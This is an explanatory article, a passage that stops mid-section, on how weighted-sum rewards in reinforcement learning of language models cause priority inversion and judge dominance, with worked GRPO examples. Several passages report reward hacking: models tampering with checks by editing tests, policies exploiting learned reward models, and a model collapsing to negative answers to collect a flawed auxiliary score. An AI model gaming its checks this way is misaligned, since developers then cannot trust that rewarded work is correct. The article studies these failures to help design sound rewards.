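# How weighted-sum rewards fail in reinforcement learning of language models: priority inversion and judge dominance

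## How several scores become one training signal

A large language model first learns by predicting the next word in vast amounts of text. Its developers then usually train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm takes one number per answer, but developers tend to care about several qualities. They want the answer to be correct, reasonably short, formatted so that a program can read it, and helpful in ways that no program can measure. So they score each quality separately, multiply each score by a weight chosen by hand, and add the results to get a *weighted-sum reward*.

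The sum can fail in two ways. In *priority inversion*, a wrong answer gets a higher total than a right one because its advantage on the less important scores outweighs its loss on correctness. In *judge dominance*, the score from another language model varies so much between answers that it affects training more than correctness does, even if the developers gave it a smaller weight. Both failures can happen without a bug in the code, because they result from the arithmetic that turns scores into changes in the model.

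### From a score to an update

The model being trained is called the *policy*, and it defines a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. It builds an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random according to the probabilities it computes. So asking the same question eight times will usually produce eight different answers, some right and some wrong. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a loop. The policy generates answers, a reward function scores them, the algorithm updates the policy's parameters, and the updated policy generates the next batch. Mistakes in scoring therefore compound, because each update changes which answers are scored next.

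The update itself follows a formula called the policy gradient. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give its most common form, which for a language model amounts to this:

g = average over tokens of [ advantage × ∇ log π(token | prompt and earlier tokens) ]

Here π is the policy, and ∇ log π(…) is the direction in which to shift the parameters to make that token more probable. The *advantage* is how much better or worse the answer scored than some baseline. The update makes the answer's tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and a larger advantage in either direction means a larger update. The graders' judgments of an answer affect the parameters only through this one number.

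Schulman and colleagues also found that repeating this step on the same samples often produces destructively large updates. Their remedy was clipping, which later algorithms kept. Once a token's probability has moved in the favoured direction by more than a set fraction (20%, say), moving it further no longer increases the formula's value.

### Who does the scoring

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a *reward model*, a second network that developers train on human or AI preferences between answers so that it can score the quality of answers it has not seen. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer instead. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name RLVR, keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function that gives a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and 0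 otherwise. This works for mathematics and for instructions when a program can check that they were followed. It also removes the need to train a reward model, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) points out.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the stronger claim that RLVR has no learned grader whose errors a model could exploit, so the only failure left is an answer that passes the check without being correct, for instance because the test cases are weak. Zhang and colleagues describe other failures that occur in practice. Checks can fail to run, so that a crash in the test environment looks like a wrong answer, and models can tamper with the check by editing files or tests. Still, developers can read and repair the rule that a program applies, which they cannot do with a reward model.

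Many training runs use both rules and reward models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a run that uses rules to score mathematics, code and logic puzzles, and reward models to score helpfulness and harmlessness on general requests.

### The four usual scores

The *primary score* is the one developers intend to take precedence, and it usually measures correctness. A *correctness checker* compares the answer with a reference or runs it against a test suite. Most checkers give a binary score. In DeepSeek-R1's training, for example, a math answer earned 1 if it matched the reference and 0 otherwise.

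A binary checker can still be wrong. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, a manual page for the widely used training library TRL, includes a sample checker that tests whether the text in the answer box is identical to the reference, so a model that writes 0.5 gets no credit when the reference is 1/2. Checkers can also reward answers they shouldn't. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which a check on observed cases alone rewarded models for listing the cases instead of finding the rule behind them. The reference itself may also be a guess. In *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026), the checker compares answers with a "pseudo-label", the most common answer among nine samples, and the method keeps a problem only if between three and seven of the nine agree.

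All other scores in the sum are *auxiliary scores*. The simplest is the format check. A checker can only grade an answer it can find, so DeepSeek-R1's developers required the final answer in a specified place, such as a box, and gave a separate reward for wrapping the reasoning in designated tags. The typical value is again 0 or 1, though some teams also penalize violations. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) uses a format reward that runs from −1 for a response with every possible violation to +1 for a response with none.

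A format check rarely makes the kind of errors a judge makes, but it does not measure content, and small mistakes in its pattern can produce wrong scores. The sample check from Hugging Face gives full marks to an answer with the right tags and nothing between them. It also rejects a well-formed answer that has a line break inside the tags, because the wildcard in its pattern does not match line breaks.

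Rewards include length terms because long answers are expensive and slow to generate. *OrderGrad* (2026) adds that models tend to overthink when they are getting a problem wrong, and that a system that samples several answers and keeps the best has to wait for the longest one. The baseline in its experiments subtracts 0.2 × L/3072 from the correctness score, where L is the answer's length and 3,072 is the maximum, so the term lies between 0 and −0.2. Other designs give a bonus for brevity, or penalise only answers that exceed a limit. The length count is exact, but the assumption that the shorter of two answers is better can be wrong, and *OrderGrad* warns that such a penalty can produce degenerate short outputs.

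The last of the four is a grade for quality, which developers obtain from a reward model or from an *LLM judge*, a language model with a prompt that tells it how to grade. It covers what no rule can capture. Formats differ a good deal:

- *MedUPS* (2026), on diagnosing uncommon medical cases, has a judge give 0, 1 or 2 on each of four criteria: whether the answer is correct, specific, grounded in the case and complete. The method then weights these 3, 1, 2 and 1 and rescales the total to lie between 0 and 1.
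- *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) asks its judge for a yes or no on every item of a rubric written for the particular medical question. Some items carry negative weights, for things a good answer should not contain.
- A reward model such as the one for helpfulness in *DeepSeek-R1* outputs a single number with no natural top or bottom.

This score also has the most ways to be wrong. Zhang and colleagues sort them into systematic bias, uncertainty about individual cases, and weaknesses that the policy comes to exploit as its answers change. The recipe for the DeepSeek-R1 helpfulness model seems designed to guard against the first two. For each pair of answers, the developers collected four judgments, shuffled which answer came first, and averaged the results. They then dropped pairs without a clear winner and made sure that preferred and rejected answers had comparable lengths overall.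 *Judging the Judges* (2026) supports the concern about length. It trained a model with 4 billion parameters for 100 steps, and answers kept growing under single judges after a brief initial dip. The notable exception was the run judged by Google's Gemini.

Researchers disagree about how much such errors hurt the final model. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards. DeepSeek-R1's developers were more cautious and used no learned reward models for reasoning tasks, because they had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale training.

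The four categories also overlap. The MedUPS judge grades correctness as one of its four criteria, and in the work on uncertainty expression, an LLM judge rather than a program decides whether an answer is correct.

### Adding and comparing

With scores s₁, s₂ and so on, and weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the weighted-sum reward is

R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + …

The weights vary widely between projects. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first model in *DeepSeek-R1*, was trained with equal weights on correctness and format. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* uses 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for format. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) uses more rewards. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a correct answer earns 2.0, and five smaller rewards for things like complete tags or a non-empty reasoning block total 1.7. On its coding problems, passing all tests earns 1.0, and the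 other four rewards total 2.1, including 1.0 for code that is not trivial or degenerate.

Developers mostly choose these weights according to their own sense of what matters. *MedUPS* states that its weights reflect priorities the team fixed in advance, that no others were tried, and that the effect of changing them is unknown. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* sets its weights to protect its primary score, which measures how faithfully the model expresses its own uncertainty. An answer that fails on this score can never receive a higher total reward than one that succeeds.

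The next step turns R into an advantage. The dominant method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers, computes the reward of each, and sets

advantage of an answer = (its reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token in the answer receives this same advantage. The original work sampled 64 answers per question, DeepSeek-R1 used 16, and TRL samples 8 by default.

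Two properties of the formula are easy to check. Adding a constant to every reward in a group changes nothing, because the mean rises by the same amount. Multiplying all the weights by ten changes nothing either, because the standard deviation grows tenfold too. Only differences within the group count, relative to the group's own spread. (If all rewards are equal the spread is zero, and *OR Else* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, a small constant in the denominator that prevents division by zero.)

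Schulman and colleagues' algorithm, PPO, instead trains a second network, the value model, to predict the remaining reward at each point in the answer. It then measures the advantage against that prediction. The value model is typically about as large as the policy, so *DeepSeekMath* dropped it to save memory and computation.

### What the training libraries do by default

Few developers write their own code for combining scores, so the defaults of the common libraries matter. TRL gives every reward function a weight of 1.0 by default. According to Hugging Face, the default aggregation, `sum_then_normalize`, adds the weighted scores and then divides by the standard deviation of the totals within the group. The alternative, `normalize_then_sum`, standardises each score separately before adding. If a reward function returns no value for an answer, the trainer by default leaves that term out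 of the answer's total.

In verl, the other widely used library, users combine the scores themselves. Ding's *Reward Loop*, a page of the verl manual, lists rules, reward models, LLM judges and hybrids of these as possible reward sources. To use a hybrid, the user writes a function that returns one score per answer, which verl's GRPO routine then standardises. A separate routine handles each score individually, but only if the user selects it and names the components. In the manual's sample function for an LLM judge, a reply that the parser cannot read counts as a score of 0, which has the same effect as a damning judgment.

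The manual for NeMo Gym, NVIDIA's toolkit for building training environments, describes the weighted sum as common practice too. NVIDIA's *Multi-Reward Verification* also explains that GRPO uses only the total, so it treats a correct but malformed answer the same as a wrong but well-formatted one if their totals are equal.

### A worked example

Take a reward with the four usual scores, each between 0 and 1:

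R = 1.0 × correct + 0.2 × format + 0.3 × brevity + 0.6 × judge

Correctness has by far the largest weight, and a developer could easily choose weights like these. Suppose the policy gives four answers to one prompt, A and B correct and C and D wrong. B is long and badly formatted, and the judge gives it a score near zero. D gets full marks for everything except correctness.

| Answer | Correct | Format | Brevity | Judge | Reward | Advantage |
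|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.44 | +1.70 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.06 | −0.55 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.01 | −0.84 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.10 | −0.31 |

For answer A, the sum is 1.0 + 0.2 + 0.06 + 0.18 = 1.44. The mean of the four rewards is 1.1525 and their standard deviation is about 0.169, so A's advantage is (1.44 − 1.1525) ÷ 0.169, or about +1.70. The same calculation for the other rows gives the wrong answer D a higher advantage than the correct answer B.

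These figures use the standard deviation that divides by the number of answers, four. The code in verl divides by one less, which gives +1.47, −0.47, −0.73 and −0.27. This shrinks every advantage by the same factor, so their signs and order don't change.

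## When a wrong answer scores above a right one

In the worked example, the wrong answer D earned 1.10 and the correct answer B earned 1.06. This is the simplest form of priority inversion, between two answers. Inversion can also occur in a single answer's advantage or between two policies. Each kind occurs under a different condition, and weights that prevent inversion between answers can still allow it between policies.

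### Between two answers

Take a right and a wrong answer to the same prompt. With a binary checker, their rewards differ by

R(right) − R(wrong) = w_c − (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …)

where w_c is the weight on correctness and each d is the wrong answer's lead on one auxiliary score. D leads B by 1 on format, 1 on brevity and 0.9 on the judge's score. Weighted, these leads come to 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.54 = 1.04, slightly more than the 1.0 that B earns for being right.

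No lead can exceed the range of its score, meaning the maximum minus the minimum. The worst case for a right answer is therefore

margin = w_c − (w₁ × range₁ + w₂ × range₂ + …)

Every right answer outscores every wrong one if the margin is positive, but if it is negative, some combination of scores lets a wrong answer outscore a right one. The margin in the example is 1.0 − 1.1 = −0.1, and raising the correctness weight to 1.2 would make it positive.

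Some published rewards have positive margins and others have negative ones. In *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, the reward for school mathematics has a margin of 0.3, if none of its five smaller rewards can go negative, while the reward for coding has a margin of −1.1. DeepSeek-R1-Zero weights correctness and format equally, which gives a margin of zero, so a right answer in broken format ties with a wrong answer in perfect format.

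A negative margin makes inversion possible but not certain. The scores tend to rise and fall together, and code that passes every test will nearly always also earn the 1.0 for not being trivial or degenerate. But the other components still add up to 1.1, which is more than the 1.0 for passing, so inversion remains possible.

The margin depends on the scores' ranges and step sizes as well as their weights. A format score that runs from −1 to +1 has a range of 2, so it counts for twice its nominal weight. A reward model's output is unbounded, so there is no margin unless the developers clip that output. If the primary score allows partial credit, w_c must be multiplied by the smallest step. With ten tests, for example, one more passing test adds only a tenth of w_c, which a modest format bonus can cancel.

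Summing also causes trouble when developers combine reward models. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, compare two responses that are both helpful enough and have equal totals for helpfulness and harmlessness, although one is dangerously harmful. They also object that a sum rewards improving an already satisfactory score as much as improving an unacceptably low one.

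They transform the harmlessness score before adding it, so that it falls twice as fast below a threshold and grows only logarithmically above it. When they tested this on Gemma 2B, a small Google model, an LLM grader preferred the result to that of an ordinary sum in 75% of comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness, excluding ties. The transformation penalizes harmful answers more heavily but doesn't rule out inversion, because a large enough helpfulness score can still outweigh the penalty.

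### In the update

Training acts on advantages, so inversion matters most if it survives the step from reward to advantage. Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, call this *advantage priority inversion*. They write the combined advantage as

A = A_primary + α × A_auxiliary

where α is the auxiliary weight. Inversion occurs when the two advantages have opposite signs and α × |A_auxiliary| is larger than |A_primary|. The combined advantage then has the wrong sign, and the update makes a right answer less likely or a wrong answer more likely.

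The condition carries over to a weighted-sum reward. Subtracting the group's mean splits each answer's result into a part from correctness and a part from everything else. In the running example, half of the answers are right, so correctness contributes +0.5 or −0.5:

| Answer | From correctness | From the other scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | +0.50 | −0.21 | +0.29 |
| B (right) | +0.50 | −0.59 | −0.09 |
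| C (wrong) | −0.50 | +0.36 | −0.14 |
| D (wrong) | −0.50 | +0.45 | −0.05 |

GRPO then divides all four sums by the same standard deviation, which does not change their signs. Only B meets the condition. It is right, but the update makes it less likely. The update also pushes against D, as it should, but less strongly than against B.

If a wrong answer outscores a right one in the same group, at least one of the two must have an advantage with the wrong sign. Either the right answer scores below the group's mean, or it scores at or above the mean and the wrong answer scores even higher. Signs can also be wrong when right answers outscore wrong ones by a wide margin.

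Suppose correctness has weight 1.0 and brevity, the only auxiliary score, has weight 0.3, so any right answer beats any wrong one by a margin of at least 0.7. A group of eight contains six right answers with full marks for brevity (1.3 each), one right answer with none (1.0) and one wrong answer with full marks (0.3). The mean is 1.1375. The long right answer scores below the mean and gets a negative advantage, even though it scores well above the wrong answer.

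This happens because a right answer's weighted correctness reward exceeds the group mean by w_c times the share of wrong answers in the group (here one eighth). As the policy improves, this lead shrinks, and smaller differences in the auxiliary rewards can outweigh it.

With a binary checker, low enough auxiliary weights rule out inversions. Yuan and colleagues argue that a lower weight only makes them rarer, because the relative sizes of the two advantages vary from sample to sample, but this is slightly too strong for the binary case. In a group of n answers that are not all right or all wrong, correctness moves each answer's advantage up or down by at least w_c/n. The auxiliary scores can move it by at most (n − 1)/n times the sum of their weighted ranges. So they cannot flip its sign if their weighted ranges add up to w_c/(n − 1) or less.

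But this limits the auxiliary scores to very little weight. Together they can carry at most one fifteenth of the correctness weight with 16 answers per prompt, and one sixty-third with 64. A finely graded primary score has no such floor, and the objection of Yuan and colleagues applies in full.

Whether every flipped sign does harm is also debatable. In the group of eight, the update moves probability from a long right answer towards short right answers, which is what a developer who adds a brevity term wants. A wrong answer, however, should not rank above a right one. Once the combined advantages are centred on their mean, even PAPO, the aggregation rule that Yuan and colleagues propose, guarantees only this ordering.

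PPO estimates a separate advantage for each token. The advantages for correctness and brevity may have the same sign for an answer as a whole but opposite signs at particular tokens, so inversion can affect part of an answer even when the total shows none.

### Between whole policies

A positive margin does not protect accuracy either. Keep the weights of 1.0 on correctness and 0.3 on brevity, and compare two policies. A careful policy reasons at length, with an accuracy of 0.90 and an average brevity score of 0.2. A quick policy has an accuracy of 0.80 and an average brevity score of 0.9. Their average rewards are

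careful: 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.96

quick: 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 1.07

Training that maximises this reward will favour the quick policy, even though every right answer outscores every wrong one. Over 100 prompts, the quick policy loses 10 points for correctness on the ten prompts it now gets wrong, but gains 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 points for brevity on every prompt, or 21 points in total. Its total reward would still match the careful policy's if its accuracy fell to 0.69.

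In general, the policy with lower accuracy wins if

w₁ × (gain in average score 1) + w₂ × (gain in average score 2) + … > w_c × (loss of accuracy)

So the weights work as exchange rates. At these weights, a rise of 0.1 in average brevity pays for three percentage points of accuracy.

This is consistent with the margin rule, because the rule compares answers that might be written, while training compares policies that the model can reach. With a positive margin, the highest-scoring answer to any prompt is a right one (if a right answer exists), so the best conceivable policy would always be right. But a language model cannot simply select the right answer. Its habits, such as how long it reasons before answering, change its accuracy on many prompts at once.

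Inversion between policies therefore requires a real conflict between accuracy and brevity. If the model could reach an accuracy of 0.90 with a brevity score of 0.9, it would earn 1.17, more than either of the other policies. Whether it can do so depends on the model and the task, and can't be determined by inspecting the reward weights.

### What fixed weights can select

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning studied this problem long before anyone trained language models with weighted-sum rewards. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) defines a scalarisation function as any rule that turns several average scores into one number. The weighted sum is the linear kind. It is convenient because the scores can be weighted and added at every step, before averaging, which produces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem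 that standard algorithms can solve.

Plotting policies on axes of accuracy and brevity shows the limits of a weighted sum. One policy *Pareto-dominates* another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the *Pareto front*, and a sensible developer would choose one of these. For any positive weights, a policy that maximises the weighted sum lies on the front. But the front may also include policies that don't maximise the sum for any choice of weights.

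Add a balanced policy to the careful and the quick one:

| Policy | Accuracy | Brevity | Reward with brevity weight w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.90 + 0.2w |
| Balanced | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.83 + 0.5w |
| Quick | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.80 + 0.9w |

No policy in the table dominates another. The balanced policy beats the careful one only when w is above 0.233 and beats the quick one only when w is below 0.075, so no weight lets it beat both. As w rises past 0.143, the best policy switches directly from careful to quick.

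The balanced policy lies below the straight line between the other two, and maximizing a weighted sum can only select points on the outer boundary, which the survey calls the *convex hull*. Roijers and colleagues illustrate this with a mining company that can dig for one mineral, for another, or for a little of both. The owner may prefer some of both, for instance to please different clients, but no pair of prices makes that the best plan.

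For policies that act at random the limit is weaker. Suppose the model behaves like the careful policy with probability 4/7 and like the quick one with probability 3/7. Its accuracy is then 0.857 and its brevity 0.5, which dominates the balanced policy. Roijers and colleagues show that this works generally: mixtures of policies on the convex hull match or dominate everything else, so developers who accept randomness need only look for the hull. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) restates the result. Language models do draw their answers at random, so the gaps in the front are a less serious objection here than for deterministic systems. (Roijers and colleagues point out that randomness is sometimes unacceptable, as when a policy decides a patient's treatment.)

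However, one training run with fixed weights won't necessarily find the mixture. At w = 0.143, the careful policy, the quick policy and every mixture of them earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor any particular mixture. At any other weight, one of the two pure policies earns the most reward. The result helps developers who first collect several policies and then choose how to combine them.

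When nobody can say in advance what the weights should be, Roijers and colleagues similarly recommend computing a set of policies first and then letting people pick one. Their reason is that choosing between actual alternatives is easier than weighing hypothetical trade-offs. For a language model, this would mean doing several training runs with different weights and comparing the measured accuracies.

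### Why "correctness first" has no weights

Many developers want correctness to come first, with brevity deciding only between equally accurate policies. This is called a *lexicographic* order because dictionaries sort words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) define the best policy in steps: find all policies that maximise the first reward, of these keep the ones that score highest on the second, and so on. They say there is generally no straightforward way to write such a task as a single reward without sometimes encouraging the agent to put a lesser objective first.

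Expected utility theory explains why. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that a person's choices between gambles amount to maximising the average of one number if, and only if, they satisfy four axioms. One of these, continuity, requires that if someone prefers p to q and q to r, they find some gamble between p and r exactly as good as q. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that a strict priority on safety breaks this axiom, and the same argument applies to correctness.

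Let p be a right and brief answer, q a right and long one, and r a wrong and long one. Someone who puts correctness first prefers p to q and q to r. Any mixture of p and r with some chance of r has accuracy below 1, so it is worse than q. With no chance of r, the mixture is p itself, which is better than q. So no mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

Under a weighted sum, some mix of p (right and brief) and r (wrong and long) always earns the same average reward as q (right and long). With weights of 1.0 for correctness and 0.3 for brevity, and brevity scores of 1 for the brief answer and 0 for the long ones, p earns 1.3, q earns 1.0 and r earns 0. A policy that gives p about 77% of the time and r otherwise earns as much on average as one that always gives q.

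Shakerinava and colleagues build on Melvin Hausner's 1954 theorem. If preferences satisfy the other three axioms but not continuity, a list of numbers can still represent them, provided the numbers are compared in order from first to last. This bears on a long debate in reinforcement learning about the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that maximising the sum of a single reward can express any goal. On this account, the hypothesis fails for goals with a strict priority.

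Replacing the weighted sum with another formula would not help. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (2022) repeats the well-known fact that no function that combines two real-valued scores into one number can represent a lexicographic order over all their possible values. In the standard proof, the function would have to give (x, 1) a higher value than (x, 0) for each accuracy x, which leaves an interval between the two values. Intervals for different accuracies could not overlap, so each would contain a different fraction. This is impossible because there are more real numbers than fractions.

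This does not conflict with the margin rule, because a binary correctness score has only two levels and a large enough weight can keep them apart. A large enough weight also works for any finite list of policies. If the smallest difference in accuracy between them is δ and the weighted auxiliary ranges total W, a correctness weight above W/δ enforces the strict order. But nobody knows δ before training, and it can be arbitrarily small because a neural network's accuracy can vary almost continuously.

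How much this costs in practice depends on the shape of the front. Imagine that accuracy peaks at 0.90 when brevity is 0.2 and falls along a smooth curve, reaching 0.80 when brevity is 0.9:

accuracy = 0.90 − 0.204 × (brevity − 0.2)²

Maximising accuracy plus w times brevity on this curve lowers accuracy by w²/(4 × 0.204), which is about 11 percentage points at w = 0.3 and about 0.1 points at w = 0.03. Cutting the weight tenfold therefore makes the loss a hundred times smaller, but brevity improves by only 0.07 instead of 0.74. A small weight can come close to a strict priority order if the front is smooth near its peak, but the auxiliary score then improves little.

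A completely strict order also has a practical drawback, because a lower criterion is useful only when several policies are equally good on the main one. Gabor, Kalmar and Szepesvari pointed this out in *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* (1998), using the example of a greedy donkey halfway between two plates of food. If it eats from one plate, somebody may steal the food on the other. They compare policies first by how much the donkey eats, counted only up to what it needs to survive, and then by how many plates it loses. Because of the cap, many policies tie on the first criterion, and the second can be used to choose among them.

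Skalse and colleagues use a tolerance instead. One of their algorithms improves the second reward on the condition that the first stays within a small distance of the best level reached so far. Each update adds up the objectives with coefficients, much like a weighted sum, but the coefficients change during training, and the one that protects the first reward rises whenever that reward drops too far. They prove that, under stated conditions, their methods converge to lexicographically optimal policies. Fixed weights cannot guarantee this in general, because the coefficient needed depends on how strongly the objectives conflict at that point in training.

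### Extra rewards that do no damage

One kind of extra reward does leave the best policy unchanged. Developers of game-playing and robotic agents often add *shaping rewards*, small intermediate rewards that help an agent learn faster, but these can go wrong. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe a bicycle-riding agent that earned shaping rewards by riding in circles. An agent can gain from such loops when it receives a reward for entering a region and no penalty for leaving it.

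Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a value Φ(s), called its potential, and a step from s to s′ earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. An agent that leaves a state of high potential pays back what it gained on entering, so circling earns nothing. Ng and colleagues also showed that, without further assumptions about the task, no other form of shaping comes with this guarantee.

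Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, added a condition for tasks that end. When all the shaping rewards of an episode with N steps are added up, the potentials of the states in between cancel, which leaves

total with shaping = original total + γᴺΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

The guarantee requires a potential of zero at the end because the agent's actions affect which state it ends in, but not which state it starts in. Grześ gives an example with two possible endings. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has a reward of zero and a potential of 1,000. For any γ above 10/99, shaping makes the second ending score higher.

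When a language model writes an answer, the first state is the prompt and the last is the finished answer. Format, length and judge scores all depend on the finished answer, so they enter the formula as Φ(last state), which has to be zero. For the same reason, a fixed penalty per token would qualify as potential-based shaping only if the whole penalty were refunded when the answer ended.

Developers could not repair these terms by rewriting them as proper shaping, either. With γ = 1, proper shaping changes the total reward of every answer to a prompt by the same constant, and GRPO removes that constant when it subtracts the group's mean. An auxiliary score can influence the policy under GRPO only by changing which answers are best, so developers have to decide how much change they want.

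### Testing a reward before training

Developers can easily find inversions between answers in advance by making up answers and scoring them. Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2026) did this in *OCRia-1 Technical Report* for a 4-billion-parameter model that turns images of document pages into structured text. Before training, they tested each of the reward's thirty-four terms, twelve of which are penalties, on constructed answers.

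The tests led them to three rules:

- If a term finds nothing to compare, it has to give zero. When such terms paid a fixed middling score instead, a blank answer collected 25% of the total reward.
- A check on order has to make sure that there is some content to put in order, since a blank answer has nothing out of place.
- A check on counts or labels has to look at positions too. Otherwise a model could earn a high score with all the right elements in all the wrong places.

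Penalties can also make a worse answer score above a better one. Rangapur and colleagues report that a penalty for short outputs can give an empty page a higher reward than a half-finished one, so for short outputs they reduce the credit for content instead. They penalize an unfinished table only if it is both unclosed and missing many of its rows. If they penalized every unclosed table, leaving a table out would be penalized less than cutting it short. Their formatting tests check only whether the required bold or italic text is present, so a model could raise its score by styling every line. To prevent this, they added a penalty for excess styling.

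Tests like these compare finished answers, so they cannot reveal a trade between policies such as the careful and the quick one. But they would catch a flaw in the running example. An answer with the required tags and nothing between them earns 0.2 for format and 0.3 for brevity, a total of 0.5 before any credit from the judge. That is almost half of what the correct answer B receives.

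## Why training can settle on well-presented wrong answers

A policy can end training less accurate than it could have been for two reasons. With a *misplaced optimum*, a less accurate policy earns a higher weighted-sum reward than a more accurate one, just as the quick policy outscored the careful one. With *stalled learning*, the more accurate policy would earn more, but training never reaches it.

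Stalled learning and a misplaced optimum look the same on an accuracy curve. One way to tell them apart is to take a more accurate policy from another run of the same model and calculate its reward under the function being tested. If it would earn more than the trained policy, learning stalled. If it would earn less, the optimum is misplaced, and longer training won't help.

### One collapse with two causes

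In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model, on hard mathematics problems with two binary scores. One rewarded a correct final answer, and the other rewarded a negative final answer. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative solution, so the second score imitates a flaw in a grader. The weight on negative answers ranged from 0.1 to 0.5.

At every weight, the model ended up answering with a negative number nearly every time, and it got only 2 to 3% of held-out problems right. Training on correctness alone reached 31%, with 3.6% negative answers. These figures are enough to apply the test:

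| Weights (correct / negative) | Accurate policy would earn | Collapsed policy earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.12 |

With equal weights, the policy that maximizes the reward is not the intended one. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the collapsed policy earns less than half the reward the same model could have earned, so learning stalled short of the optimum. The switch between these two cases occurs at a weight of about 0.23 on negative answers.

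Li and colleagues also study equal weights in a simplified setting, where a policy chooses between a hard action aimed at correctness and an easy one that always earns the auxiliary score. They prove that GRPO's average update leads to the easy action from any starting point. In one of their examples, the hard action is right 91% of the time and earns the auxiliary score 10% of the time, for an average total of 1.01. The easy action is right only 10% of the time but averages 1.10. The optimum is misplaced, and an exact policy gradient, with no sampling noise, also leads to the easy action.

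Accuracy can rise for a while even when the reward's optimum is bad. When the simulated policy starts out choosing the hard action 45% of the time and the easy one 5% of the time, the hard action becomes more common before it declines.

Stalled learning is harder to predict from the weights. The larger Qwen3-4B did not collapse into negative answers when trained with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. It solved 62% of problems in at least one of four attempts, compared with 63% after training on correctness alone. But when the auxiliary score rewarded brevity, the same weights led the model to give bare guesses nine tokens long.

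### Why easy scores improve first

Let p be the probability that an answer has some yes/no property, such as being correct. A model controls p through a number called a logit, z, which can take any value:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the property earns a score with weight w, its average contribution to the reward is w × p. The gradient, which sets how strongly training pushes on the logit, is

d(w × p)/dz = w × p × (1 − p)

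The factor 1 − p shrinks the gradient when there is little left to gain. The factor p shrinks it when successes are rare, because the policy learns only from answers it samples.

Suppose 1% of a model's answers are correct and half are well formatted. With a weight of 1 on correctness and 0.2 on format, the gradients are

correctness: 1 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099

format: 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05

Format has a fifth of the weight and five times the gradient. The two are level only when accuracy reaches about 5%.

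A model can start out producing mostly well-formed answers that are almost never correct. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, tested an untrained 1-billion-parameter model, OLMo-2, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. When the prompt only described the required tags, 62.6% of answers were well formed and 0.08% correct. Some repeated the question inside the tags, and others contained fragments of web code. With three worked examples in the prompt, 94.2% were well formed and 18.3% correct.

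At the same weights of 1 and 0.2, the format gradient is almost 60 times the correctness gradient with the first prompt, but the correctness gradient is about 14 times the format gradient with the second. So three examples in the prompt can reverse the learning order.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) shows that when correctness is the only score, this division changes the gradient's dependence on accuracy p from p(1 − p) to its square root. For a hard problem with 1% accuracy, the gradient rises from 0.0099 to about 0.1. In a weighted sum, however, correctness and format share the same divisor, so the division doesn't strengthen correctness relative to format.

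Small groups make the imbalance worse. At 1% accuracy, 92% of groups of eight contain no correct answer, and in those groups the division cancels the format weight, however small it is. If correctness and format vary independently, the ratio rises from five to one to roughly eighteen to one.

Format is not always the easier score to learn. When *SAW* (2026) trained a model with equal weights on ToolRL, a tool-calling task, the correctness reward levelled off early while the format reward kept changing. Which score the policy learns first depends on how often it already earns each one and how much reward each one gives, and developers can measure both before training.

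### How early gains make right answers rarer

A slow start on correctness becomes a problem when the quickest way to improve format also makes right answers rarer. It would be harmless if format simply improved first and correctness followed.

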